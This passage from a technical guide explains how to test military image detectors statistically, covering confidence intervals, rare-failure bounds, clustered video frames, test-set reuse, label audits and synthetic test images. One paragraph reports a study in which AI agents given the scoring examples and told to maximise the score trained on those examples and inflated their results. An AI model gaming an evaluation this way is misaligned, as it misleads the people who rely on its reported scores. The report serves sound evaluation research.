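Here s is the measured score, n is the number of independent images, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. For a score of 90 out of 100, the interval runs from about 83 to 94 per cent. Because 85 per cent lies inside that interval, the test does not establish that the model meets the requirement.

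*Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) derives the interval. If the true rate is p, scores from samples of n images scatter around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The interval contains every p within 1.96 of these standard deviations of the measured score. If the tester repeated the test many times with fresh images, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true rate.

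A simpler textbook formula, s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n), is unreliable near 100 per cent. For a model that finds 20 boats out of 20, it gives an interval from 100 to 100 per cent, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. The Wilson interval runs from 84 to 100 per cent. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a paper on testing language models, advises against the simpler formula for test sets with fewer than a few hundred examples.

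The number of test images needed depends on how close the model's score is to the requirement. Suppose the requirement is 85 per cent. A model that finds the boat in 180 of 200 images scores 90 per cent, and the lower end of its 95 per cent confidence interval is just above 85 per cent. A model that scores 86 per cent would need about 4,900 images for the lower end of its interval to reach 85 per cent.

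The Wilson interval does not suit every score. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) points out that it assumes a fixed denominator. Recall has one, the number of boats in the test images, but the denominator of precision is the number of boxes the model draws, which can vary. Mean average precision is not a proportion, so the Wilson interval does not suit it either. No interval accounts for conditions missing from the test images.

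### Showing that a failure is rare

Suppose an army wants to be sure that its detector almost never labels an ambulance as a military truck. The tester shows it 300 ambulances and it gets all of them right. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

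n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 300 ambulances without a mistake, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. A single failure raises the number of trials needed by more than half:

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
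|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

If a drone crew needs five minutes to film each new scene, 3 million scenes take more than 28 years of continuous flying. Such long filming times are one reason to accept that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. That judgement comes from slides on the Pentagon's guidebook for developmental testers, published by CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre.

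The smallest possible test also often fails good models. A detector with a true failure rate of 1 in 200, half the rate that a limit of 1 in 100 allows, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. Even at 1 in 1,000, the chance is 74 per cent. A larger test that allows a few failures is fairer to the vendor but needs more images.

### Video frames are not independent trials

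These formulas assume that trials are independent, meaning that success in one does not make success in another more or less likely. Frames from one video clip are not independent, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. A detector that misses a truck in one frame will probably miss it in the next.

If every clip has the same number of frames, testers can estimate the damage with the design effect:

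Design effect = 1 + (frames per clip − 1) × within-clip correlation

Effective sample = total frames ÷ design effect

The correlation between frames in a clip is 0 if success in one frame is unrelated to success in the others, and 1 if the detector always succeeds or fails on the whole clip. If a test uses 1,000 frames, 50 from each of 20 clips, and the correlation is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5. The 1,000 frames then carry about as much information as 39 independent images. For a score of 90 per cent, the confidence interval widens from 88–92 per cent to about 77–96 per cent.

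Labelling more frames from the same clips barely helps. With 10,000 frames from the 20 clips, the effective sample size is still 40. Keeping the original total of 1,000 frames but drawing them from 200 clips, five from each, raises it to 333. The testing budget is therefore better spent on more flights than on more labels.

The tester rarely knows the correlation, and clips differ in length. Resampling by clip, also called a cluster bootstrap, avoids both problems. A program draws 20 times at random from the 20 clips, putting each clip back after drawing it, so some clips appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the score on all the frames of the drawn clips, then repeats the process thousands of times. The interval is the range covered by the middle 95 per cent of these scores. The method also works for precision, F1 and mAP. *RAVEN-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of questions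 about aerial video in colour and infrared, resamples its 100 pairs of videos in this way and keeps the twelve questions about each pair together.

The correction can be large. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026), a study of models that predict what happens next in a video, drew its 27,000 trials from 704 videos. Resampling whole videos made the intervals up to 2.12 times as wide, equivalent to making the test set about 4.5 times smaller. *RipBench* (Dumitriu, Ralhan and colleagues, 2026) tested models that detect rip currents, which carry swimmers out to sea, on 9,559 frames of beach footage from only 71 videos. The best detector had an F2 score of 0.715 (F2 resembles F1 but gives recall more weight), with an interval from 0.56 to 0.83. For a simple proportion measured on 9,559 independent images, the interval would be only about 0.02 wide.

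Clips can also depend on one another. If five clips come from the same flight, the tester should resample flights rather than individual clips, which requires a record of each clip's flight. A single long recording has no separate clips to resample, so *Does it matter which Gaussians you pick in 4D Gaussian streaming?* (2026), a paper on streaming 3D scenes, resamples blocks of consecutive frames.

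Resampling is unreliable when there are few clips, and it fails completely when the detector makes no mistakes, because every resample is then also free of mistakes and the interval shrinks to a single point. The tester has to go back to counting, treating each clip as one trial. If the detector gets through 20 clips without a failure, it could still fail in up to 14 per cent of clips.

### Comparing two models

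An army choosing between two detectors should run both on the same images. Some images are hard for every model, and comparing the detectors image by image removes that shared difficulty from the result.

Suppose that, on 1,000 independent images, detector A is right on 900 and detector B on 920. Their separate intervals, 88–92 per cent and 90–94 per cent, overlap, but this does not rule out a real difference. McNemar's test compares the detectors using only the images on which exactly one of them is right. If B alone is right on 30 images and A alone on 10, a split at least this uneven would occur in about 0.2 per cent of tests if the detectors were equally good. If B alone is right on 80 and A alone on 60, the difference in score is still 20 images, but the probability rises to about 11 per cent. The tester therefore needs the results for each image, not just the two scores.

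To compare two models on video, a tester can repeatedly draw clips at random, score both models on them and record the difference. Dumitriu and colleagues compared a model that draws boxes around rip currents with one that traces their outlines this way. The models' separate F2 intervals, 0.51–0.81 for boxes and 0.40–0.78 for outlines, mostly overlap, but the interval for the difference, 0.015 to 0.142 in favour of boxes, excludes zero.

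That comparison applies to two particular trained models. When the same group retrained models, changing only the random starting point, F2 typically varied by 0.01 to 0.04. An army buying a finished model file can ignore this variation, but it matters if the vendor plans to retrain the model before delivery.

A small test can miss a large difference between two models, so finding no difference does not show that they are equal. This matters when a vendor has retrained a detector to work at dusk and the army wants to know whether it still works at noon. The tester should choose in advance the largest loss in score the army would tolerate, say two points, and accept the new version only if the entire confidence interval for the loss falls below that limit.

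### Results for each condition

In the earlier example, 3,000 vehicles were spread over 120 combinations of conditions, an average of 25 in each. If the detector finds 23 of 25 vehicles in one combination, the interval is 75 to 98 per cent. To show that a detector scoring 90 per cent exceeds 85 per cent in every combination, the tester would need about 200 independent vehicles in each, or 24,000 in all.

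Testing many groups can also make the detector look worse than it is in some of them. Suppose its true recall is 90 per cent in all 120 combinations. By chance alone, about one of them will show recall of 72 per cent or less, and an official might ban the detector from conditions where it works as well as it does elsewhere. The tester can reduce this risk by naming the most important conditions before the test, collecting enough images for those, and checking any surprising result on new images. *RipBench* had only five test videos from one camera viewpoint, and Dumitriu and colleagues call the results for that viewpoint indicative only.

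### Using the same test images again

A confidence interval also assumes that nobody used the test images to choose the model. Suppose a vendor submits 20 versions of a detector, all with a true accuracy of 90 per cent, and keeps the one with the highest score. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the chosen one will score about 91.8 per cent on a test set of 1,000 images and about 95.6 per cent on one of 100.

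In theory, the error in test scores can grow much faster with the number of models tested when the vendor uses each score to decide what to try next. According to the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the possible error for k models chosen in advance and n test images grows in proportion to √(log k ÷ n). For models chosen in response to earlier scores, it can grow in proportion to √(k ÷ n). Going from 10 models to 1,000 multiplies the first by 1.7 and the second by 10. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how a tester can limit this error by controlling what each reported result reveals about the test data.

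In practice, reusing test sets has done far less harm than the worst case would suggest. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two photograph collections that researchers had reused for almost a decade, closely following the original collection procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The newest models fell least, and the ranking hardly changed. This is evidence against reuse as the cause, because the developers of the newest models had had the longest time to adapt to the old images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. The result should still concern a government tester, because a careful attempt to repeat the same collection procedure moved ImageNet scores by more than ten points, while sampling error with 10,000 test images was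 at most about one point either way.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues) examined 120 competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants see their scores on one part of the test data while another part stays hidden until the end. Reusing the visible part typically affected accuracy by less than one point. Most of the exceptions either had very small test sets (one had 209 public examples) or had not divided the data at random.

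Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) made the newest direct measurement of how much tuning on the test set raises a score, in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 models and chose training settings, such as the learning rate, once by the score on separate data, as textbooks recommend, and once by the score on the test set. With 30 settings to choose from, choosing on the test set added 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and about 1 to 1.6 points on a small language task. Nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs gained nothing, almost always because both methods picked the same settings. The best model was the same either way. However, the experiment covers one random search, and a vendor who studies each result before making the next change could gain more.

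*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) proposes that these effects are mild because competing models tend to make the same mistakes. Another possible explanation, from *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), is that a test with many classes is harder to overfit. A test for a detector that only separates military from civilian vehicles has only two classes, so it would get less of this second protection.

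AI agents now do some of this development work and can try hundreds of versions of a model. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents built on Anthropic's Claude develop models for eight tasks. When the agents saw only scores, they found no overfitting. They then gave agents the scoring examples and told them to maximise the score above all else. The score reached a new best at 102 points, and at 38 of these it was more than 10 per cent better than the score on hidden data, often because the agents had trained on the examples. Withholding the test images from developers therefore seems to matter more than limiting the number of submissions.

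Agents also did as well when they learned only whether each version had beaten their previous best. A government could give vendors the same minimal feedback, but a vendor needs to know that its detector fails at dusk to fix it. Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that when feedback covers separate criteria, the size of test set needed in the worst case can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks. In 95 per cent of trials that used results on separate tasks, the attacker's model came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones, compared with 49 per cent of trials that used a single overall score. These attacks were deliberate, so they do not show how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

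A tester can avoid the conflict by keeping separate sets of images for diagnosis and for the final decision. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), another textbook, suggests keeping several test sets and using each one only for development after a round of testing.

### Bayesian and sequential testing

New test images are expensive, especially when each independent one requires a flight. Bayesian methods can reduce the number needed by using earlier evidence. The tester begins with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each possible true rate is before the test, and updates it with the results. A uniform prior treats every rate as equally plausible. With this prior, 90 successes in 100 trials give a 91 per cent probability that the model's recall is above 85 per cent. An official can weigh that probability directly against the consequences of being wrong, which a confidence interval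 does not allow.

The uniform prior barely reduces the testing needed. To be 95 per cent sure that a failure rate is below 1 in 100, the tester needs 298 trials without a failure instead of 299. Outside evidence can save more. If earlier tests justify a prior equivalent to another 200 failure-free trials, 98 new ones are enough. But those earlier tests may have used an older version of the model or a different camera, so someone has to decide how much they still count. A vendor and an army may disagree, so the tester should also report the result under a sceptical prior. For a failure rate of one in a million, a prior that saved much testing would have to replace millions of trials that nobody ran.

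Bayesian models can also share evidence between conditions. If a detector has been tested on only 25 vehicles in snow, its results in rain and fog help to estimate its recall in snow. This narrows the interval but pulls each estimate towards the average, so if the detector performs much worse in snow than in the other conditions, the estimate for snow will be too high.

Sequential testing saves trials by allowing the tester to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the army will reject a detector with recall of 85 per cent and wants to accept one with 92 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk of error each way. A test of fixed size needs about 220 vehicles. In a sequential probability ratio test, the tester keeps a running total:

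Each vehicle found adds ln(0.92 ÷ 0.85) = 0.079

Each vehicle missed adds ln(0.08 ÷ 0.15) = −0.629

The tester accepts the detector if the total reaches 2.94 and rejects it if the total falls to −2.94. On average, a decision takes about 120 vehicles if recall is 92 per cent and about 100 if it is 85 per cent. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for T&E Guidebook* (2025) includes sequential analysis among its topics.

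Testers must fix the stopping rule before the test. A tester who runs an ordinary 5 per cent significance test after each of ten equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 19 per cent chance of finding a difference when none exists. The trials must also be independent and in random order. If the first 40 vehicles all come from one sunny afternoon, the detector can pass before being tested in any other weather. If the test stops after 120 vehicles, testers have only those 120 to divide among all the conditions in which the army plans to fly.

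## Checking the test images themselves

The calculations so far assume that the labels are right and that the test images resemble the images the model will process in use, but either assumption may be wrong. If 5 per cent of the labels in a classification test are wrong, a model that makes no mistakes scores only 95 per cent. If none of the test images shows snow, 5,000 of them are no better than 50 for predicting how the model performs in snow.

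An audit checks the test data for wrong labels, copies of training images, conditions that happen to reveal the class, and missing conditions. An outside tester can do some of this alone, but the rest requires the training images, which vendors usually don't share.

| Problem | Can a tester find it without the training images? |
|---|---|
| Wrong or missing labels in the test set | Yes |
| Near-identical images within the test set | Yes |
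| Copies of training images in the test set | No |
| A condition that gives away the class in the test set | Yes, if someone recorded the condition |
| The same giveaway in the training set | No, though new test images that break the pattern can expose its effect |
| Conditions missing from the test set | Yes, given a list or sample of the conditions expected in use |
| Conditions missing from the training set | No, though low scores may hint at them |

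Many of these checks are available in DataEval (2026), a Pentagon-funded open-source library. Its results need interpretation. The documentation page *Acting on Results* describes every output as "a prompt to investigate, not a verdict".

### Wrong and missing labels

Wrong labels can be common even in a well-known test set such as ImageNet, the photograph collection that Recht and colleagues rebuilt. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared ImageNet's 50,000 validation labels with a careful human relabelling and found that 11.1 per cent were wrong. Among the images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong, 61 per cent had wrong labels. With a different relabelling, the two figures were 15.7 and 69 per cent. The two relabellings agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86 per cent of images, so even a corrected label is partly a judgement.

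An auditor with limited time can start with the images where several unrelated models all disagree with the label. But if the auditor corrects only the labels that count against the model under test, the model's score will rise unfairly, because wrong labels that favour it stay in place. Checking a random sample of images as well shows how large that bias might be.

Guo's result also matters for anyone who builds a "hard" test set from images that existing models fail on, because this procedure collects wrong labels too. In one such benchmark, ImageNet-Hard, 32 per cent of the images taken from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. Rescoring those images against the objects people had found in them changed the best model's accuracy by only about one percentage point, so the wrong labels affected the scores less than the error rate suggests. AI reviewers cannot yet fully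 replace people in checking labels. In another benchmark, a human annotator's labels implied that 10 per cent of the original labels were wrong, while two models that process both images and text found 4 per cent.

In object detection, the usual labelling error is a missing box. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2026) relabelled four widely used datasets. Annotators made three passes over each image to mark every object they could see, others drew boxes, and at least 11 people voted on the class of each object. The table gives the errors as a percentage of the original number of boxes. "Large, clear objects" are at least 40 pixels high, and at least 80 per cent of the votes agreed on their class.

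| Dataset | Missing boxes, all objects | Missing boxes, large clear objects | Misplaced boxes, large clear objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 44.1 | 7.3 | 9.5 |
| KITTI (driving) | 57.4 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| Pascal VOC (everyday scenes) | 11.6 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| Cityscapes (driving) | 8.4 | 3.6 | 2.1 |

Most of the missing objects were small. KITTI's creators had left some out deliberately by marking certain regions as not worth labelling. Experts who checked samples estimated that the new labels still missed 3.8 per cent of the objects in Cityscapes and 11.6 per cent in KITTI.

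Missing labels penalise the better detector, because a detector that finds an unlabelled distant truck gets a false alarm, while one that misses it loses nothing. Penquitt and colleagues found that correcting the labels changed the models' scores but left their ranking largely the same. But when *RePOPE* (2025) corrected COCO labels in a benchmark that tests whether models can tell if a given object is in a picture, the ranking by F1 changed considerably. Even a stable ranking would not protect an army from accepting or rejecting the wrong detector, because a requirement such as "recall above 85 per cent" depends on the score itself.

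DataEval's *Data Integrity* describes an automatic search for wrong classes. It uses the images' embeddings and computes for each image:

Label score = average distance to the nearest images of the same class ÷ average distance to the nearest images of any other class

A score of 1 or more means that an image labelled "tank" lies at least as close to images of another class as to other tanks, so someone should look at it. By default, the software averages over up to 50 neighbours. This check cannot find an object that nobody labelled, and at most 2.6 per cent of the original boxes in any of the four datasets had the wrong class. Penquitt and colleagues also found that current methods for detecting label errors do well on artificial errors but struggle with real ones. For a detector's test set, the most useful check is probably to pay a second group of people to look for unlabelled objects.

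### Copies of training images

An auditor who has the training images as well as the test set can find exact copies by computing a hash, a short code derived from an image's data, and looking for codes that match. But the code changes completely if someone compresses the file again or brightens the image slightly, so the auditor also needs a perceptual hash, which changes little when the picture changes little. The software computes one in four steps:

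1. Shrink the image to a small grey square.
2. Break the square down into patterns of light and dark, from broad to fine, and keep only the broadest.
3. Write 1 for each pattern that is stronger than the median and 0 for each that is weaker.
4. Compare two images by counting the positions at which their codes differ. A count below a chosen limit marks them as near-duplicates.

checkmaite's *dataeval Cleaning Tutorial*, a guide to running these checks, warns that the basic method is likely to fail on images that someone has cropped, rotated or flipped. A variant in DataEval computes the code for all eight combinations of quarter turns and reflections, which deals with rotations by right angles and with flips. Neither version will match two photographs of the same truck from different angles. Comparing embeddings may find such pairs, but it can also pair two different trucks of the same model.

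A tester who has only the test set can use these methods only to find repeated images within it, which reduce the effective sample size. A vendor that won't share its training images could share their hashes instead, although the tester would have to trust that the list was complete. A simpler safeguard is to test on images taken after the vendor delivered the model file. These cannot be in the model's training set, although they may show the same vehicles at the same training ground.

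Duplicates are only one form of leakage, in which a model benefits during a test from information it will not have in use. DataEval's *Data Leakage* cites a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan that found leakage had undermined results in 329 papers across 17 scientific fields. *D-LeDe*, a paper on driving images by Babu, Pandey and colleagues, calls leakage a very common problem that developers often overlook when they split their data. Examining the images will not reveal every form of leakage. For instance, if a developer used the test scores to choose between versions of a model, only the developer's records will show it.

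### Conditions that give away the class

Military footage often has range readings and aiming marks burned into the picture. As DataEval points out, these tend to appear when an operator has already found a target, so a model can learn to detect the marks instead of the target. Such a model will do well on test images from the same source but fail on footage without the marks.

Weather, location and camera type can give away the class in the same way. Suppose a test set has 500 tanks and 500 lorries, and 450 of the tanks but only 50 of the lorries stand in snow. A model that looks only for snow will be right 90 per cent of the time. The measure that DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage* calls balance can reveal this. It is based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing the condition reduces uncertainty about the class:

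Mutual information = sum over every pair of class and condition of P(both) × ln[P(both) ÷ (P(class) × P(condition))]

Balance = mutual information ÷ the smaller of the two entropies

Entropy is the uncertainty in one variable, −Σ P ln P, and is 0.693 for two equally common classes. In the example, tanks in snow and lorries on bare ground each make up 0.45 of the images, and the other two combinations make up 0.05 each. Mutual information is 2 × 0.45 × ln(0.45 ÷ 0.25) + 2 × 0.05 × ln(0.05 ÷ 0.25) = 0.368, so balance is 0.368 ÷ 0.693 = 0.53. Balance ranges from 0, when snow and class are unrelated, to 1, when the class can always be predicted from whether there is snow.

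checkmaite's *dataeval Bias Tutorial* recommends investigating values that approach or exceed 0.5. The example only just reaches that level, so the rule is lenient. If 400 of the 500 tanks and 100 of the lorries stood in snow, looking for snow would still give the right answer 80 per cent of the time, but balance would be only 0.28.

Balance can be measured only for conditions that someone recorded, and small samples can inflate its value. A high value does not prove that a model uses the shortcut. To find out, the tester needs images of tanks on bare ground and lorries in snow, and should score the model on those images separately.

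### Conditions that are missing

Testers can find missing conditions by listing the ones expected in use and counting the images for each, but this requires records of each image's weather, time and place, which they often lack. Geometric methods don't need these records. They treat each image's embedding as a point in space, on the assumption that similar images lie close together.

DataEval's coverage measure identifies isolated images. Its adaptive version calculates the distance from each image to its kth nearest neighbour, with k set to 20 by default, and flags the images with the largest distances. By default it always flags 1 per cent of the images, however good or bad the dataset is, so the result is a list of images to inspect, not a measure of the dataset's quality.

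The other version uses a fixed radius r, and flags any image with fewer than k others within it:

r = (1 ÷ √π) × [2k × Γ(d/2 + 1) ÷ n]^(1/d)

Here n is the number of images, d is the number of dimensions in the embedding, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The formula comes from the volume of a ball in d dimensions. If the images were spread evenly through a cube with sides of length 1, a ball of radius r inside the cube would hold 2k of them on average.

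That works in two or three dimensions, but embeddings often have hundreds. With 1,000 images, k = 20 and 100 dimensions, r is about 2.4, while two random points in the cube are typically about 4.1 apart. The method would flag almost every image in a perfectly evenly spread dataset. Real embeddings are not spread evenly, so the adaptive version is better.

Both versions flag only images that exist. If a test set has five snowy images, coverage may pick them out as isolated. If it has none, there is nothing to flag. Completeness is an attempt to find such empty regions. As DataEval's *Completeness* describes it, the software cuts each dimension into intervals, which divides the space into boxes, and reports:

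Completeness = boxes that contain at least one image ÷ all boxes

An empty box may represent a missing condition, such as a partly hidden ship, or an impossible one, such as a flying car, so a person has to interpret it. The number of boxes also multiplies with each added dimension. Cutting ten dimensions into three intervals each produces 59,049 boxes, and 3,000 images can fill at most 5 per cent of them. That version of DataEval accepted no more than ten dimensions.

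The current version of DataEval uses the same name for a different calculation. It estimates how many directions the images vary in and divides by the total number of dimensions. If the images vary equally in 30 of 100 dimensions and not at all in the rest, completeness is 0.30. A tester who reports completeness should state which version of the software produced it. Neither calculation measures whether the images match the mission, so a test set that varies in every direction might still contain no snow, even if the model will be used in snow.

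For that comparison the tester needs some images, with or without labels, from the mission area where the army will use the model. A drift statistic measures how far apart the two sets of images are. DataEval's *Distribution Shift* describes several. The simplest, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, is the largest gap between the two sets' cumulative distributions of one measurement, such as brightness. If 20 per cent of the test images but 65 per cent of the mission images are darker than a certain level, and the gap is no larger at any other level, the statistic is 0.45.

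Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole embeddings:

MMD² = average similarity within the test images + average similarity within the mission images − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

Similarity = e^(−distance² ÷ 2σ²)

The setting σ determines how close two embeddings must be to count as similar. If both sets come from the same conditions, images are as similar across the sets as within them, and MMD² is near 0. To test whether a value is larger than chance would produce, the software pools the images, randomly splits them many times and recalculates MMD² for each split.

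With enough images, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so testers should also check its size. Frames from a few video clips can also produce a false alarm, because random splitting treats them as independent. Even a large difference may not affect the model's accuracy. For example, new camera settings may change the embedding of every image without causing any errors. Armed forces can also compute these statistics after deployment, as described in a later section on records from use.

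### The lowest achievable error

Sometimes the images cannot support the accuracy that an army wants. Suppose a civilian lorry and a military truck look identical when they are 8 pixels long, and 70 per cent of such images show lorries. The best possible classifier will always answer "lorry" and be wrong 30 per cent of the time. If these images make up a fifth of the data and all the others are clear, the lowest achievable error is 0.2 × 0.30, or 6 per cent. Statisticians call this the Bayes error rate:

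Bayes error rate = average over all images of (1 − probability of the likeliest class, given the image)

Nobody knows these probabilities for real images, but the label of an image's nearest neighbour gives some information about them. If a share q of a group of near-identical images are lorries, the best classifier's error on the group is the smaller of q and 1 − q. A classifier that copies the nearest neighbour's label is wrong whenever the two labels differ, which happens with probability 2q(1 − q). For q = 0.7, the two errors are 0.30 and 0.42. The nearest-neighbour classifier's error is always between one and two times the best achievable error (the Bayes error rate), so measuring it puts limits on that rate.

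DataEval's *Performance Limits* recommends using the majority label among five neighbours, which gives tighter limits. With two classes:

Upper bound = share of images whose label differs from the majority of their five nearest neighbours

Lower bound = upper bound ÷ (1 + 1/√5)

If 60 out of 1,000 images disagree with their neighbours, the Bayes error rate is between about 4.1 and 6 per cent. With m classes, where m is more than two, the lower bound is:

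Lower bound = [(m − 1) ÷ m] × [1 − √(1 − (m ÷ (m − 1)) × upper bound)]

The documentation prints 2m where this formula has the second m. That appears to be a misprint, because in a worked example from DataEval, 2m would put the lower bound at 4.2 per cent, above the upper bound of 4 per cent. The software's output, 2.04 per cent, fits the formula given here.

The bounds assume that the images are independent, the labels are correct, and there are enough images for neighbours to be practically interchangeable. Wrong labels raise the estimate, while near-duplicates lower it because each copy's nearest neighbour is its duplicate, which has the same label.

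The bounds also describe the embedding, not the images. An embedding from a model trained on holiday photographs may discard the details that separate two types of truck, so the classes overlap even if a better model could tell them apart. A high estimate therefore does not prove that a requirement cannot be met. DataEval goes too far in advising that an upper bound above the permitted error means the constraint is in the data, not the model. If an army permits 5 per cent error and the bounds are 4.1 and 6 per cent, the requirement may still be achievable. Even a lower bound above 5 per cent would rule out only classifiers that use that embedding.

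### Filling a gap with synthetic night images

In *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*, Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) at the software company Kitware measured how a gap in the test images can affect a choice between two models. They used two public image collections. One comes from trail cameras, which are triggered by the movement or heat of wildlife and record colour by day and mostly grey infrared at night. The task is to decide whether an image contains an animal. The other comes from cameras on cars, and the task is to detect objects in the street.

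For each task, they trained one model on daytime images only and another on day and night images. They then built test sets with few night images, using 864 day and 100 night images from the trail cameras and 1,000 day and 100 night images from the cars. Finally, they added more night images, either real ones or synthetic ones generated from the daytime images. Trail-camera scores are F1 and driving scores are mAP@50.

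| Test images | Trail cameras: trained on day | Trail cameras: trained on day and night | Driving: trained on day | Driving: trained on day and night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real day only | 0.711 | 0.694 | 0.526 | 0.517 |
| Real night only | 0.073 | 0.445 | 0.354 | 0.411 |
| Synthetic night only | 0.100 | 0.452 | 0.372 | 0.411 |
| Test set short of night images | 0.705 | 0.694 | 0.467 | 0.462 |
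| Same, with real night images added | 0.603 | 0.645 | 0.427 | 0.443 |
| Same, with synthetic night images added | 0.591 | 0.642 | 0.403 | 0.417 |

On both tasks, the day-only model ranks first on the test set with too few night images, and adding night images of either kind reverses the ranking. An army that trusted the original trail-camera result would have bought a model that almost never works at night.

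The day-only model's initial leads were 0.011 and 0.005. Hashemi and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and with about 1,000 images, differences this small could easily be chance. The night-time gap on the trail cameras, 0.073 against 0.445, is far too large to be chance. Even the better model is weak. If F1 is calculated for the "animal" class and half the night images contain an animal, a program that always answered "animal" would score 0.67.

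The table also suggests the simpler remedy of scoring night images separately. The trail-camera test set already contained 100 of them, and their score would very probably have exposed the day-only model without any synthetic images. Synthetic images are most useful when the tester has no labelled images of a condition, or too few to score.

Hashemi and colleagues made the synthetic images in three steps. They first used a vision-language model, which can compare pictures with text, to label each image with the better fitting of two descriptions, such as "day" or "night". It identified night images with precision and recall of 95 per cent in the trail-camera images and 98 per cent in the driving images. To see which conditions might affect the model, they then sorted the embeddings into six clusters. In the trail-camera data, 79 per cent of the night images fell into one cluster, a higher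 share than for any other condition they tried.

Next, a generator turned daytime images into night ones while keeping the objects in place, so the original labels still applied. Physics-based degradation, covered in the next section, is less suited to changing a whole scene this way. Last, they checked the generated images with the drift, coverage and completeness measures. For the trail cameras, drift was 0.104 between synthetic and real night images, compared with 0.290 between day and night images.

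The main limitation is that the generator had to learn from real night images in the same collections. An army with that many night images could label some and test on them. The method may still save labour, because the generator's training images need no boxes, but the boxes it carries over from daytime images can be wrong. A pedestrian who is easy to see in the daytime image may be invisible in the night version, and the test would still count a miss if the model didn't detect them.

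A poorly matched generator can produce badly misleading scores. When Hashemi and colleagues applied the driving generator to trail-camera images, the day-only model scored 0.282, nearly four times its real night score. The embedding measures correctly showed that these images were a poor match. The measures were less useful in the reverse experiment, which applied the trail-camera generator to driving images. By those measures, the generated images were less like real night images than ordinary daytime images were, yet the detectors scored 0.366 and 0.409 on the generated images, close to their real night scores.

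The driving generator's own images also passed the measures, although both detectors scored about 0.025 lower with these images added than with real night images added. Hashemi and colleagues suspect that the generator lost fine detail, which measures of the whole image do not capture. The scores on night images alone show no such drop, so the cause is uncertain.

The model comparison covered only day and night. The automatic labels were less accurate for rain and snow, with precision of 78 and 79 per cent. For these conditions, the generator often did little more than darken the sky, and it did not add the wet roads and umbrellas that appear in real rain. The search for gaps used only eight pairs of descriptions that people had written in advance, so it could not find a condition they had not thought of.

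### Neuron coverage

Software engineers measure what share of a program's code their tests have run, because a line that no test has run may hide a fault. Pei, Cao and colleagues applied the same idea to neural networks in *DeepXplore* (2017). A network is made of simple units called neurons, each of which produces a number in response to an image:

Neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test image ÷ all neurons

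The measure requires access to the inside of the model, but not labels or training images. However, a neuron counts as covered once a single image activates it, so the score rises quickly and then stops distinguishing between test sets. If each image activated a random tenth of the neurons, 50 images would cover 99.5 per cent of them. The comparison with code is also loose, because recognising a truck depends on many neurons acting together. A network can fail on a new combination of neurons even if earlier images activated each of them separately.

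The evidence on whether higher neuron coverage finds more failures is discouraging. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) modified programs that generate deceptive images so that the images also raised neuron coverage. The test sets with higher coverage revealed fewer defects, looked less natural and led the models to give a narrower range of answers. Because the images were made to deceive the models, the experiment does not settle whether neuron coverage could reveal a shortage of ordinary night photographs. But it gives an official no reason to treat high coverage as evidence of a thorough test, and a count of the night images would be more informative.

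## Degrading images in controlled steps

When a test set lacks images of some condition, a tester can often make them by degrading existing images. This is the usual way to measure natural robustness, which is how well a model maintains its performance when weather, lighting, blur, noise or the sensor changes. The tester changes one factor in labelled images by known amounts, scores the model at each step and finds where the score falls below the requirement.

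Suppose an army requires recall of 85 per cent and wants to know how high its drone can fly. Flying higher makes each pixel cover more ground, so the tester shrinks the images in steps and runs the detector on each version, using the threshold that crews will use:

| Ground covered by one pixel (cm) | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (per cent) | 93 | 92 | 90 | 87 | 71 | 38 |

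The detector passes at 25 centimetres and fails at 30. The tester would then add steps between the two, because a sudden drop leaves crews little margin for error. The average over all six steps, 78.5 per cent, would hide the drop. *CNS-Bench* (2025) reports that image classifiers can rank differently under mild and severe degradation, which an average can also hide.

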